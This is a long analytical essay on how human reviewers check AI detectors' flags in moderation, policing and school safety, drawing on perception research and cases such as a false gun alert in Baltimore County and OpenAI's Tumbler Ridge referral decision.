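Gaggle presents its reviewers as an effective filter. In *Unlocking Student Safety*, a post on the company's website, McIntosh-Goldman (2025) writes that the reviewers sent alerts for less than 3% of the content the AI had flagged that school year. That figure can be true even if schools find most of the alerts needless. Suppose the AI flags 10,000 items, 100 of which are real problems, and the reviewers send schools 300 alerts, 90 of them for real problems. The reviewers have dismissed about 98% of the wrong flags, but 70% of the alerts are still wrong.

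School staff can also misjudge flags. They may dismiss an essay about depression as homework when its author needs help, or act on a meaningless alert. In Lawrence, it was sometimes impossible to check whether a flag was right. An assistant principal allegedly questioned students about photography assignments that Gaggle had flagged as child pornography, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kansas School District Officials Shed AI Free Speech Suit*, which reports that a judge dismissed the claims against school officials. All the students involved denied that their photographs contained nudity, according to an account quoted by EFF. But the images had disappeared from the school accounts, and even administrators couldn't see what Gaggle had flagged.

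## Attention, deference and the design of the review task

Most of the accuracy figures so far come from short tests in which people had little to do but look carefully. Real reviewers work for hours on flags that mostly turn out the same way, often with the machine's answer already on the screen. These conditions affect what they notice. An organisation can design the work to reduce the damage, though nearly every measure takes staff time.

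### Long shifts and hurried decisions

The British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals late in a watch. In an experiment he published in 1948, participants spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in small, regular jumps. Occasionally the pointer made a double jump, and they had to press a key. They missed a larger share of them after the first half-hour than during it. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement.

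Reviewers have an advantage over participants in classic vigilance experiments such as Mackworth's, who had to catch a brief signal. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that an image in a screening task stays up until the screener moves on. Performance can still decline. According to *Understanding face matching*, people who compare faces over a long session can get worse at noticing that two photographs show different people, but remain about as good at recognising two photographs of the same person. Time pressure and lack of sleep have a similar effect. Fatigue is therefore more likely to make an officer accept a wrong match than reject a correct one.

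Breaks help. When Mackworth's participants alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, the decline largely disappeared. But that schedule needs twice as many people, unless they can do other useful work between sessions. Breaks may not prevent every lapse, because attention also drifts from moment to moment. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 60 people searched for rare or common targets, and attributes most of the missed rare targets to mind wandering.

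Giving people more time per item helps mainly by preventing the harm caused by rushing. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, people under time pressure relied more on the algorithm. But making people wait before they answer doesn't stop them from missing rare targets. Employers therefore have good reason to drop quotas that force reviewers to rush, but less reason to impose a delay. In the earlier example of a platform with 10,890 flags, an extra 30 seconds per flag would add about 91 hours of work.

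### Rare violations

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching cluttered images miss a target more often when few of the images contain one, which is known as the low-prevalence effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when at most one image in ten has one. It also cites miss rates of up to 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, though rarity is unlikely to be the only reason for such high rates.

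Megan Papesh and Stephen Goldinger found the same effect with faces in 2014, as summarised in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024). Participants wrongly accepted 25% of mismatches when half the pairs showed two different people, but nearly half of them when only 10% of the pairs did.

People miss rare things partly because they stop searching sooner and partly because they want stronger evidence before they report one. Wanting stronger evidence can look like an improvement to a platform that tracks only precision. In the earlier example, reviewers confirmed 90% of the 900 correct flags and cleared 95% of the 9,990 wrong ones. If rarity made them more reluctant to confirm flags, they might confirm only 70% of the correct ones but clear 98% of the wrong ones. They would then confirm 630 violations instead of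 810 and wrongly uphold about 200 flags instead of 500. Precision after review would rise from 62% to 76%, but reviewers would restore 180 more violations.

Many attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect have failed. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) list several in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Using eye trackers to show people which parts of an image they hadn't looked at didn't reduce the effect, and neither did splitting crowded images in half. Filming people as they searched improved detection overall but didn't close the gap between rare and common targets. Having two people search gave mixed results.

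### Seeded test items

A more successful approach is to add targets so that they are less rare. In one experiment by Becker and colleagues, students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. For about half the students, one version of the task mixed in another 50 displays, all containing a T, and showed them where the T was after each one. This raised the share of displays with a T from 10% to 25%. The students found more of the Ts in the original displays, with hardly any false alarms. In a later experiment with two possible targets, adding targets in this way raised the share of real targets found from 68.0% to 75.6%.

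The benefit was narrow. When students had to look for both Ts and Os but every seeded item was a T, they got no better at finding Os. Eye tracking showed that, with seeded items in the task, people looked at about as many letters as before but looked sooner at those resembling the usual seeded target, which may explain the result. If this carries over to moderation, seeding a queue with last year's slurs will help reviewers find those slurs but will do little to help them find the coded insults now used instead.

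Airports have long used a similar method called threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray image of a real traveller's bag and tells the screener afterwards that it was a test. Many countries require it. It has mainly been used to train and monitor screeners, and US screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training. Experiments by Becker and colleagues suggest that the inserted pictures may also directly help screeners find real threats, as long as they resemble those threats.

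Seeding takes staff time and may reduce accuracy. Adding 50 test items to every 250 real ones gives reviewers a fifth more items, which would take the example platform about 36 more hours at a minute each. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the bursts of frequent targets in Wolfe's earlier version also increased false alarms, which on a platform would be wrongful removals.

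Rewards are another option. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets better when some targets earned more than others, although rarity still affected detection more than reward did. But a platform that paid reviewers extra for each violation would give them a reason to see violations in harmless posts.

### When a rare category widens

Rarity can also have the opposite effect and lead people to apply a category more broadly. In 2018, David Levari and colleagues showed people single dots, ranging from blue to purple, and asked whether each was blue. At first, half the dots came from the blue end. As blue dots became rarer, people called more of the ambiguous ones blue. Participants also judged more of the neutral faces to be threatening as threatening faces became rare, and more of the ambiguous research proposals to be unethical as unethical ones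 became rare. A moderator whose queue contains less and less real hate speech might start to remove posts that are merely rude.

*Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) helps to explain how rarity can have opposite effects. The study asked 25 people without medical training whether pictures of white blood cells showed a blast cell, which is often a sign of leukaemia. Partway through, the share of blast cells dropped from 50% to 20%. When participants learned after each picture whether they were right, they became more reluctant to call a cell a blast. Without that feedback, their willingness to do so hardly changed. Medical professionals showed the same pattern, but the shift was smaller.

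People learn from feedback how rare the target is, and they adjust. Telling them the base rate in advance can have the same effect. The category seems most likely to widen when people have neither feedback nor the base rate and the boundary is vague, as it is between blue and purple. Hate speech also has a vague boundary, but whether two photographs show the same person has a definite answer. Accordingly, face-matching experiments without feedback have had mixed results. Some found a small shift towards reporting more mismatches, and one found none.

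Regular feedback is therefore a sensible way to keep a moderator's standard from drifting, but it can make the moderator miss more real violations. It also requires someone to produce correct answers. The reluctance to flag can outlast the conditions that caused it. Participants who had become reluctant to call cells blasts during the feedback part of the experiment stayed that way in the next part, when half the cells were blasts again and they received no feedback. A moderation team that has adjusted to a quiet month may also be slow to react to a surge of abuse.

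### Deferring to the machine

In a 2010 review of research on automation bias, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that it affects experts as well as novices, and that neither training nor instructions reliably prevent it.

*Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) measured how much a suggested answer changes people's judgments. In the study, 376 volunteers rated pairs of faces on a seven-point scale, from absolutely certain that they were different people to absolutely certain that they were the same person. Some volunteers saw only the faces. Others also saw a label saying "same person" or "different people", supposedly from a computer or another person. Each pair carried one label for half of these volunteers and the opposite label for the rest, so the difficulty of the faces couldn't explain the result. The labels shifted ratings by a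 full step, for instance from "not sure" to "somewhat certain" that the faces matched.

The volunteers in this experiment could tell matching from non-matching pairs just as well with labels as without them. The label changed how much resemblance they required before calling a pair a match. Parasuraman and Manzey had explained automation bias largely as a problem of attention, but these volunteers were already looking at the faces as carefully as people who had no label, so urging reviewers to concentrate may achieve little. In an earlier experiment by Matthew Fysh and Markus Bindemann, people followed an algorithm's labels even after being told to ignore them.

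A face recognition algorithm's decision influences people's judgments more when the faces are harder to compare. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found this with faces partly covered by masks in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*.

Telling reviewers how often a detector is wrong may not make them defer to it less. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, tested this with a face recognition program that was about 93% accurate. They told participants at different times that its accuracy was 95%, 70% or unknown, which made no significant difference to how well participants did with the program's help. When the program was wrong, participants did worse than the average for people without help, though the face pairs it got wrong may also have been harder for people.

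### Hiding the score or the flag

Organisations can show reviewers the detector's verdict, its score, both or neither. One argument for showing the score is that reviewers can see when the verdict is uncertain. In experiments by Mueller and colleagues, people compared 160 pairs of faces, 10% of them mismatches, helped by a program that got every pair right. Those who saw its similarity score distinguished matches from mismatches as well as those who saw only "match" or "mismatch", but they were less inclined to say "match" and less confident when the score was close to the program's threshold.

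Kokje and colleagues got a less encouraging result with a program that made mistakes. Showing a similarity percentage along with the verdict raised participants' accuracy by about one percentage point overall, but all the gain came from pairs the program had judged correctly. On pairs it had misjudged, participants did no better and perhaps slightly worse. So a score seems better than a bare verdict, but there is little sign that it helps reviewers catch the program's mistakes.

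Hiding both is difficult because reviewers know what the detector decided about each item if the queue contains only flagged ones. To hide the flag, the platform has to mix in unflagged items, and adding one for every flagged item would double the number of items to review, though it would also reveal some of what the detector missed. Hiding the flag would also deprive reviewers of useful help, since a detector that points to ten seconds of a two-hour video saves them from having to search for those seconds.

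A compromise is to ask for a judgement before revealing the machine's answer. Participants in the experiments by Mueller and colleagues rated each pair alone, then rated it again after seeing the program's output. Their second ratings were more accurate, but nobody reached the 100% they could have achieved by copying the program. The first ratings weren't fully independent of the program. People who saw only its verdicts leaned further towards "match" in their first ratings than people who saw scores, so its output on earlier pairs was influencing how they judged later ones. Asking twice takes longer, but it leaves a record of what the reviewer thought before seeing the answer. An organisation can combine that record with the detector's score, as Towler and colleagues did successfully with separate ratings.

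The same precaution matters for second reviewers. In the experiment by Howard and colleagues, labels supposedly from another person influenced volunteers as much as labels from a computer, even though the volunteers trusted people less. A second reviewer who sees the first one's decision is likely to be swayed by it, which makes their judgements less independent and a majority vote less useful. Hiding the first decision costs almost nothing once an organisation is paying for two readings.

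### What filtering makes rare

A detector makes violations less rare in the review queue than they are among all posts. On the example platform, they make up 0.1% of all posts but 8.3% of the queue. A more precise detector would bring the queue closer to an even mix of violations and wrong flags, and beyond that point wrong flags would be the rarer items.

| Queue | Precision of flags | Rare item | Mistake that rarity encourages |
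|---|---|---|---|
| Example platform | 8.3% | Real violation | Clearing a correct flag |
| Evenly mixed queue | 50% | Neither | Neither in particular |
| Metropolitan Police alerts, 2024–25 | 99.5% | Wrong flag | Upholding a wrong flag |

The last row is an inference from the research on rare targets. Only about one police alert in 200 was wrong, which is far rarer than the mismatches in these experiments. (The force's ten false alerts are too few to show whether its officers fit the prediction.)

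Some experiments support this inference. In *You shall not pass*, people checking photo IDs made more mistakes on the rarer kind of pair, whether mismatches or matches made up 20% of the total. Fysh and Bindemann gave people a round in which the algorithm was always right and told them how they were doing. Afterwards, as Kokje and colleagues recount, those people relied on the algorithm more and made more mistakes when it was wrong. Officers who have seen dozens of correct alerts in a row are in much the same position.

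In the most direct test of whether the frequency of mismatches affects accuracy, Kokje and colleagues gave 78 people advice from their face recognition program in three blocks of 40 pairs of faces, with mismatches making up 50%, 10% or 5% of the pairs. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the blocks, even on the mismatches. But the 10% block had only four mismatches and the 5% block only two, and each block used different faces, so one unusually easy or hard pair could have changed the result. Participants did lean towards answering "match" when mismatches were rare.

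Participants in that test also received no feedback, whereas Papesh and Goldinger, who found a large effect, did give feedback. This difference fits what Lyu and colleagues found with blood cells. It also suggests that the prediction is more worrying for the police than for moderators. An officer who stops someone usually learns soon afterwards whether the alert was right, and so learns that alerts are nearly always right, while a moderator often never finds out.

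In a high-precision queue, the rarity of false alarms and deference to the detector both make reviewers more likely to accept a flag. In a low-precision queue, the two effects conflict, because deference still favors accepting the flag but reviewers have learned to expect false alarms. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the detector and the reviewers, so it is worth measuring.

The police could seed false alerts as airports insert pictures of guns. To make one alert in ten wrong, a force with 99.5% precision would have to add about 106 false alerts to every 1,000 that the system generates, or roughly one per deployment if each deployment produces ten alerts. The software would have to tell the officer that an alert was a test as soon as the officer answered, before anyone approached a passer-by. If the results with letters are a guide, the tests should also use close lookalikes,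 since learning to reject an obviously different face would do little to help an officer tell two brothers apart.

### Reviewing product ads with and without AI

Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026) show in *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* how machine findings change what reviewers report. Their company, Anoki, generates 15-second video ads from product listings. AI models, which they call judges, compare each scene with the catalogue photographs and flag problems such as an extra pocket or a garbled label. Reviewers accept or reject each finding and add anything the AI missed.

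Five employees reviewed 120 ads with the AI's findings on screen. Two reviewers then went through 60 of the same ads with the findings hidden. One of them, here called the repeat reviewer, had seen these ads with the findings about two weeks earlier.

| | Findings shown | Findings hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes where reviewers marked the product wrong | 58% (majority of reviewers) | 26% (average of two reviewers) |
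| Scenes marked by the repeat reviewer | 57% | 19% |
| The repeat reviewer's first, middle and last 20 ads | 61%, 50%, 59% | 25%, 21%, 12% |
| Median time per ad, all reviewers | 4.1 minutes | 2.9 minutes |

The extra time alone doesn't explain the difference. When reviewers without findings spent at least 4.1 minutes on an ad, they marked only 35% of scenes, compared with 65% for the majority who reviewed the same ads with findings.

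When the findings were hidden, the repeat reviewer's marks also declined over the session, and reviews became much quicker. With findings on screen, the marks stayed steady. Seeing the findings may have helped this reviewer stay attentive, but the other reviewer's marks stayed steady even without them. The repeat reviewer may simply have been bored by ads they had seen before.

Reviewers rejected the AI's mispronunciation flags on 153 of 187 lines but accepted 75% of its findings about products. When they accepted a product finding, they kept the AI's category for the problem 91% of the time. The category was filled in automatically on acceptance, so reviewers had to take an extra step only if they disagreed with it. A platform that wants reviewers to judge independently which rule a post breaks could leave that field blank, though each post would take a few seconds longer to review.

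It is hard to know whether the additional marks were correct. On a separate set of 120 scenes, labelled by people who hadn't seen the AI's output, the AI caught 26 of 29 defective scenes and wrongly flagged 30 of 91 clean ones. In the main review it flagged 70% of scenes. If its error rates were the same there, about 65% of all scenes in that review were defective, and reviewers working alone missed more than half of the defects. But if the AI raised more false flags in the main review, the reviewers who saw its output were accepting its mistakes. The main set has no such independent labels, so Agarwaal and colleagues cannot say how much of the difference was due to over-trust.

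The AI also missed problems that a reviewer might not have looked for. Reviewers marked a problem with the script in 88 reviews, and in 60 of those the AI had found nothing wrong. A form that skipped the script question whenever the AI found nothing wrong would not have asked it in those 60 reviews. Anoki therefore asks every question about every ad. A platform doing the same would ask whether a post flagged for nudity also contains a threat.

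These results apply only partly to moderation. The reviewers worked for the company that built the system, only two of them worked without the AI's findings, and only one did the task both ways. They compared a product with photographs of it, whereas moderators often have to judge what somebody meant. The AI also gave the location and evidence for each problem, so its influence may differ from that of a bare flag. Anoki deliberately tolerates false flags because reviewers can reject one with a click, but a moderator who accepts one may delete an innocent person's post.

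### Disturbing material

Some reviewers spend their days looking at violence and abuse. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health.

Several of the measures that improve accuracy make this harm worse. If three people each read every flag on the example platform, they will see its 900 correctly flagged violations 2,700 times in total, and seeded test items would add to that exposure. Seeding helped only with targets like the seeded ones, so a reviewer who looks for footage of killings would need test items that resemble it. Milder substitutes would probably help less. Making extra copies of child sexual abuse images for tests would be hard to justify.

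Blurring an image, removing its colour or muting a video can make review less distressing, but sometimes the hidden detail decides the case and the reviewer has to check the original. Hash matching spares reviewers from seeing the same known image repeatedly, if the organisation accepts the risk of a wrong entry in the database.

A daily limit on exposure mostly costs money. At one minute per flag, the example platform needs about 23 eight-hour shifts, and each reviewer sees around 40 real violations per shift. A limit of 20 a day would require about 45 half-shifts instead. The total hours of review stay the same, but the platform has to find and train twice as many people and give them other work for the rest of the day.

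## What happens after the reviewer decides

Breaks, test items and second readers protect nobody if the reviewer's decision never reaches the people who can act on it. For the decision to help, someone has to warn the police or the target when a threat is confirmed as real, and everyone who received the alert has to stop acting on it when a harmless person is cleared.

These later steps reduce protection just as the earlier ones do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector flags 80% of the people who are planning an attack and reviewers confirm 90% of those flags. The company refers half of the confirmed cases to the police. The police find 80% of the people in those cases and stop half of those they find. The system then prevents about 14% of attacks. Perfect reviewers would raise that only to 16%, but referring three-quarters of the confirmed cases would raise it to nearly 22%.

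### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

In October 2025, a gun-detection system flagged Taki Allen, a student who was holding a bag of crisps outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Omnilert's system scans security camera images for anything that looks like a firearm. Omnilert said its own reviewers had looked at the image and passed it to the school district's safety team. The safety team saw that there was no gun and cancelled the alert.

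The principal, who hadn't noticed the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct for support. Officers arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed Allen and searched him, but found no weapon.

On paper, the district's reviewers made no mistake, since they received one wrong flag and cleared it. Omnilert said its system had worked as intended, and the police said their officers had responded appropriately to the information they had. Each organisation could defend its own part because none was responsible for making sure the cancellation arrived.

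The more people receive an alert, the harder it is to withdraw. If ten people receive one and each has a 95% chance of noticing the cancellation before acting, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of them will miss it. One remedy is to alert reviewers first and everyone else only after a reviewer has confirmed the gun. This delays the response to a real gun, and a school may reasonably refuse even a short delay.

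A school that prefers to alert everybody at once can mark the alert as unconfirmed and name one person to decide whether to call the police, after checking the alert's current status. Anyone who sees a gun should still call immediately. The system can also ask each recipient to acknowledge a cancellation and keep prompting those who don't. Anyone who has passed on the alert must also pass on the cancellation, including to the police dispatcher, who can recall the officers or at least tell them that reviewers found no gun.

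### The stop of Shaun Thompson

In London, the Metropolitan Police's cameras misidentified Shaun Thompson as his brother. He showed officers his identity documents, but they still held him and threatened to arrest him.

An alert may give officers less legal power than they used here. South West Londoner cites a study in *Data & Policy*, which concluded that under British law even a correct match doesn't by itself amount to reasonable suspicion. Police need reasonable suspicion to detain someone for questioning about a suspected crime, so a match alone doesn't oblige a person to cooperate. On this reading of the law, Thompson shouldn't have had to prove that the software was wrong.

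A police force could set written rules for when officers must end a stop. For example, officers might have to let a person go once a document shows a different identity, unless they have separate grounds to hold them. Some people carry false documents, so officers would need some room for judgement. But the officers who made the stop are poorly placed to exercise it, because they have already committed to the match. A named supervisor at each deployment could hear the evidence by radio and order the officers to end the stop.

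Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, lost their High Court challenge. According to the Metropolitan Police, the court found that the policy complies with human rights law and contains "clear, precise and effective safeguards". Sir Mark Rowley, the Metropolitan Police commissioner, said the judgment confirmed that the force was using the technology "responsibly and with care".

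Rowley's claim goes further than the ruling, which concerned only the written policy. That policy dates from seven months after Thompson's stop. The ruling is good evidence that the force has lawful rules for deploying the cameras, but not that officers now release people promptly when an alert turns out to be wrong.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account for violating the company's rules on violence. Reviewers confirmed the violation, but the company didn't tell the police.

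Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, described scenes of gun violence to OpenAI's chatbot over several days. Human reviewers had to decide whether the account broke OpenAI's rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it. In a letter to Canada's minister for AI, OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained that the company had seen no "credible and imminent planning" of violence (O'Leary, 2026).

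About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed the account, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, but management decided against it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. People now suing OpenAI claim that two employees who reviewed the account considered the user a credible threat and recommended telling the authorities, according to McIntyre (2026), *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*. British Columbia is also suing and alleges that OpenAI's leaders applied a "higher threshold" than the reviewers did, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. No court has tested these claims. If they are true, the reviewers considered the danger credible, and the decision may have depended on whether it was also "imminent".

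On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five children and an education assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself.

She had got around the ban by opening a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI's system for recognising banned users failed to catch. O'Leary writes that the company discovered it only after the attacker's name became public. Banning a person who may be dangerous has a general weakness. If the ban works, the company can no longer see what that person is planning, and if it fails, the person may continue on an account that nobody connects with the earlier warning.

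OpenAI's reviewers also saw only some of the relevant information. After the attack, the police said that officers had visited the family home several times because of mental health concerns and had once seized guns there, which they later returned. The Decoder reports that Van Rootselaar had also allegedly simulated a mass shooting in a shopping mall on the gaming platform Roblox. Chats that don't reveal a plan may therefore still be worth referring to the police, who can combine them with what they already know. Nobody can say whether the police would have done so here, or whether it would have prevented the attack.

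Even after the shooting, police investigators in Canada learned indirectly, through the FBI on 15 February, that OpenAI had found two accounts, according to court documents described in CityNews' *Court documents reveal confusion around number of shooters in Tumbler Ridge killings* (2026). OpenAI has since promised to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI had already begun to loosen its criteria before the attack, according to O'Leary's letter of 26 February. With advice from mental health and law enforcement experts, it decided that a risk could be imminent even if the user's chats did not reveal the target, means and timing of an attack. She writes that under the revised rules OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025. The company also promised to get better at finding banned users who return and to periodically reassess its detectors'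 thresholds.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the current procedure. Trained reviewers see the flagged material, the conversation around it and relevant patterns in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case to a more detailed investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess the overall risk. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

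OpenAI still notifies the police when it sees an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The standard is worded much as before, and the main change is in what the company accepts as evidence of such a risk. The description doesn't include the structured criteria or the number of people OpenAI refers, so outsiders can't tell how much more often it now calls the police.

### The cost of referring more people

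The Tumbler Ridge attack alone is not enough evidence that OpenAI's old standard was too strict, because a looser standard would also have applied to everyone else whose chats looked similar. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and some of them write violent fiction, vent their anger or describe thoughts that frighten them.

To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose reviewers confirm violent-content flags on 10,000 accounts a year, and ten of those users will later attack someone.

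| Standard for referral | Users referred | Future attackers referred | Harmless users referred | Future attackers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible and imminent | 50 | 2 | 48 | 8 |
| Credible | 1,000 | 7 | 993 | 3 |
| Every confirmed account | 10,000 | 10 | 9,990 | 0 |

Dropping the word "imminent" brings five more future attackers to police attention, along with 945 more harmless users, or 189 for each attacker. Referring every confirmed account adds only three more attackers beyond that, along with 8,997 more harmless users, or 2,999 for each attacker.

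Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much good a referral does. Write p for the chance that a user will attack someone, s for the chance that a referral prevents the attack, H for the harm an attack does and W for the harm of a needless referral, including the police time it takes. Referring a user does more good than harm if:

p × s × H > (1 − p) × W

Suppose an attack does 10,000 times as much harm as a needless referral, and a referral prevents one attack in five. The company should then refer anyone with more than about a 1 in 2,000 chance of carrying out an attack. That includes the extra users referred under the "credible" standard, who have a 1 in 190 chance. The company shouldn't refer every account, because the users this would add have only a 1 in 3,000 chance.

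But if the police receive so many referrals that they can properly investigate only a few, a referral might prevent just one attack in a hundred. The break-even point rises to about 1 in 100, and the company should keep the "imminent" standard. The right standard therefore depends partly on police capacity, which the company can't work out by reading chats. The company should agree on the standard with the police and revise it when they report what came of earlier referrals.

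The harm of a needless referral could also be much greater than assumed in the calculation. Armed officers might arrive at the home of someone in a mental health crisis. People who fear a police visit may stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, and then neither the software nor a person can direct them to help. O'Leary cites users' privacy as a reason for caution. British Columbia responds in its complaint that OpenAI's privacy policy already allowed it to share personal data with the authorities to protect the public. That permission doesn't settle how often OpenAI should make referrals.

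Judging the June 2025 decision without hindsight requires knowing how many other accounts looked equally worrying at the time and what those users went on to do. Not calling the police seems hard to defend if there were five such accounts, but the case for calling about this one is much weaker if there were 50,000. OpenAI could investigate this by giving experienced assessors a mixture of old cases, including this one with the identifying details removed, and asking which they would refer. The assessors shouldn't know which user later killed people.

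A written standard should specify how likely, how serious and how soon the harm must be. It should also cover threats that are credible but not imminent, because many worrying cases will get no response if the only option is an emergency call. A company might send these cases to a non-emergency police contact or have a reviewer look again after a month. The later review is possible only if the company leaves the account open under close watch or can recognise the user elsewhere. If managers can overrule reviewers who recommend a referral, the standard should specify which manager decides and require that person to record the reasons.

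### Lawsuits and inquiries

By November 2026, OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, faced 41 lawsuits in a California federal court over the shooting. Victims' families and survivors brought most of them, and the province and the local school district are also suing. Altman has apologised for not alerting the police.

Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users. On 18 November, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss all the lawsuits. It argues that it had no duty to warn anyone, that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, and that the US Constitution's free speech guarantee protects conversations with a chatbot. Its lawyers also say that none of the account's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school,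 according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026).

Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that OpenAI argued in September that British Columbia was the right place for a trial because the witnesses and records are there. The families reply that nearly everyone involved in reviewing the account worked in California. The judge set a hearing on that dispute for 17 December. She was also due to hear a request from the Wall Street Journal's publisher to unseal records in the case. The chat history could show what information the reviewers had, but OpenAI wants to keep it sealed and says releasing it could harm the police investigation.

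No official body has yet ruled on the referral decision. British Columbia's privacy commissioner is investigating, but OpenAI has gone to court to challenge an order to hand over documents (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). A coroner's inquest will also examine the shooting (Narcity, *RCMP boss Duheme says it's still too soon to release details*). Canadian regulators found in May 2026 that OpenAI had broken privacy laws, but that finding concerned the data used to train ChatGPT (BetaKit, *OpenAI violated Canadian privacy laws, federal and provincial watchdogs say*).

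If the courts find a duty to warn, AI companies will probably refer more people to the police. A company would risk a large lawsuit for each referral it failed to make, but would rarely pay anything for a needless one. Most of the burden of needless referrals would fall on the police and the people they visited.

### Tips that police cannot open

American child protection investigators already deal with a system that encourages companies to report too much. US companies must report child sexual abuse material that they find on their services to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which forwards the reports, known as tips, to the police. The REPORT Act of 2024 extended this duty to child sex trafficking and the enticement of children. It also raised the fines for failing to report, but there is no matching fine for sending a useless tip.

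A correct tip can also be hard to use because the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches by the government. Police normally need a warrant to open someone's private files, but the amendment doesn't restrict private companies. If a company's employee has already opened a file, the police don't need a warrant to look at what the employee saw. Courts call this the private search doctrine. When only software has examined the file, it is less clear whether there was an earlier search for the police to repeat.

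In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software matched four email attachments to images that Google staff had identified earlier as child sexual abuse material. Nobody at Google opened the attachments before the company reported them. An investigator then opened them without a warrant and used what they showed to obtain warrants for the suspect's email account and home. The federal appeals court for California and other western states held that opening the attachments was an unlawful search. Google had known only that the files matched earlier images in a general category, while the investigator learned exactly what they depicted.

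In *United States v. Maher* (2024), the appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states also held that a hash match alone does not allow police to open a file without a warrant, but it upheld the conviction because the police had acted in good faith. Appeals courts covering some other states have accepted a hash match as reliable enough for police to open the file without a warrant. Whether police need a warrant therefore depends on where they are, and a cautious investigator will get one anyway to avoid having the evidence excluded at trial.

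If a classifier flags a new image, perhaps nobody has ever looked at it, so the argument for opening it without a warrant is probably weaker still. To get a warrant, the investigator has to persuade a judge that the file is likely to contain evidence of a crime, without having seen it and often without knowing how reliable the classifier is.

A short review at the company can save the police a lot of work. Suppose a company sends 1,000 tips, each with one file. At a minute per file, its staff could look at all of them in about 17 hours. If they don't, and each warrant takes an investigator two hours, the police need 2,000 hours to get the warrants before they can open the files. Skipping the review saves the company wages and spares its staff from seeing the images, but investigators still have to look at them.

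In early 2026, investigators from the task forces that handle these cases complained that Meta was sending them large numbers of tips they couldn't use, and blamed its reliance on AI for moderation. They said some tips described nothing criminal, while others suggested a crime but lacked the images or messages needed to pursue it. Meta replied that it has supported the police for years and answers their emergency requests quickly.

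Meta's reply doesn't really address the complaint, since a company can respond quickly to police requests and still send them poor tips. The warrant rule explains only part of the complaint. It delays the use of some correct tips, but tips about things that aren't crimes are a failure of precision, and German police also receive many of those. A reviewer who opened each file before reporting it could help with both problems by removing harmless material and giving the police firmer legal grounds to look at the rest.

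Meta has said that people will keep making decisions about reports to law enforcement as it hands other reviews to AI. How much this helps investigators depends on whether those people open the reported file. If an employee opens it and the report records this, the police can usually open it too. If the employee only reads a language model's summary and approves the report, a person has made the decision without anyone viewing the file.

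The form companies use to send tips to NCMEC has a field for whether the company viewed the whole file. Leaving it blank can force the police to get a warrant even if an employee viewed all of it. A good referral of any kind also includes the original item, the messages around it, the times, and whatever the company knows about the user's identity and location. British Columbia alleges that OpenAI had a name, an email address and an approximate location for both of the attacker's accounts, which would have given the police somewhere to start.

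The referral should also include the reviewer's doubts. Officers who read that a student "may be holding a gun, image unclear" can approach more carefully than officers who read that a student has a gun. The referral should name someone at the company who can answer questions and withdraw it if new facts show it was wrong. Otherwise the police may keep investigating someone the company no longer suspects.

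## Measuring whether the review works

When police report back on the cases a company refers to them, the company learns how many referrals were worth making, but nothing about the flags its reviewers cleared or the violations its detector missed, because nobody investigated those. To find out, it has to have specialists rejudge samples of cleared flags and unflagged items without seeing the first decision.

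### Which sample answers which question

| Sample drawn from | What it measures |
|---|---|
| All flagged items | The detector's precision |
| Flags that reviewers confirmed | How many confirmations are wrong |
| Flags that reviewers cleared | How many real violations reviewers let go |
| Everything scanned, flagged or not | The base rate and the detector's recall |

On the example platform, the detector flags 900 of the 1,000 violating posts and 9,990 harmless ones. Reviewers confirm 1,310 of these flags, about 500 of them wrongly, and clear 9,580, including 90 real violations.

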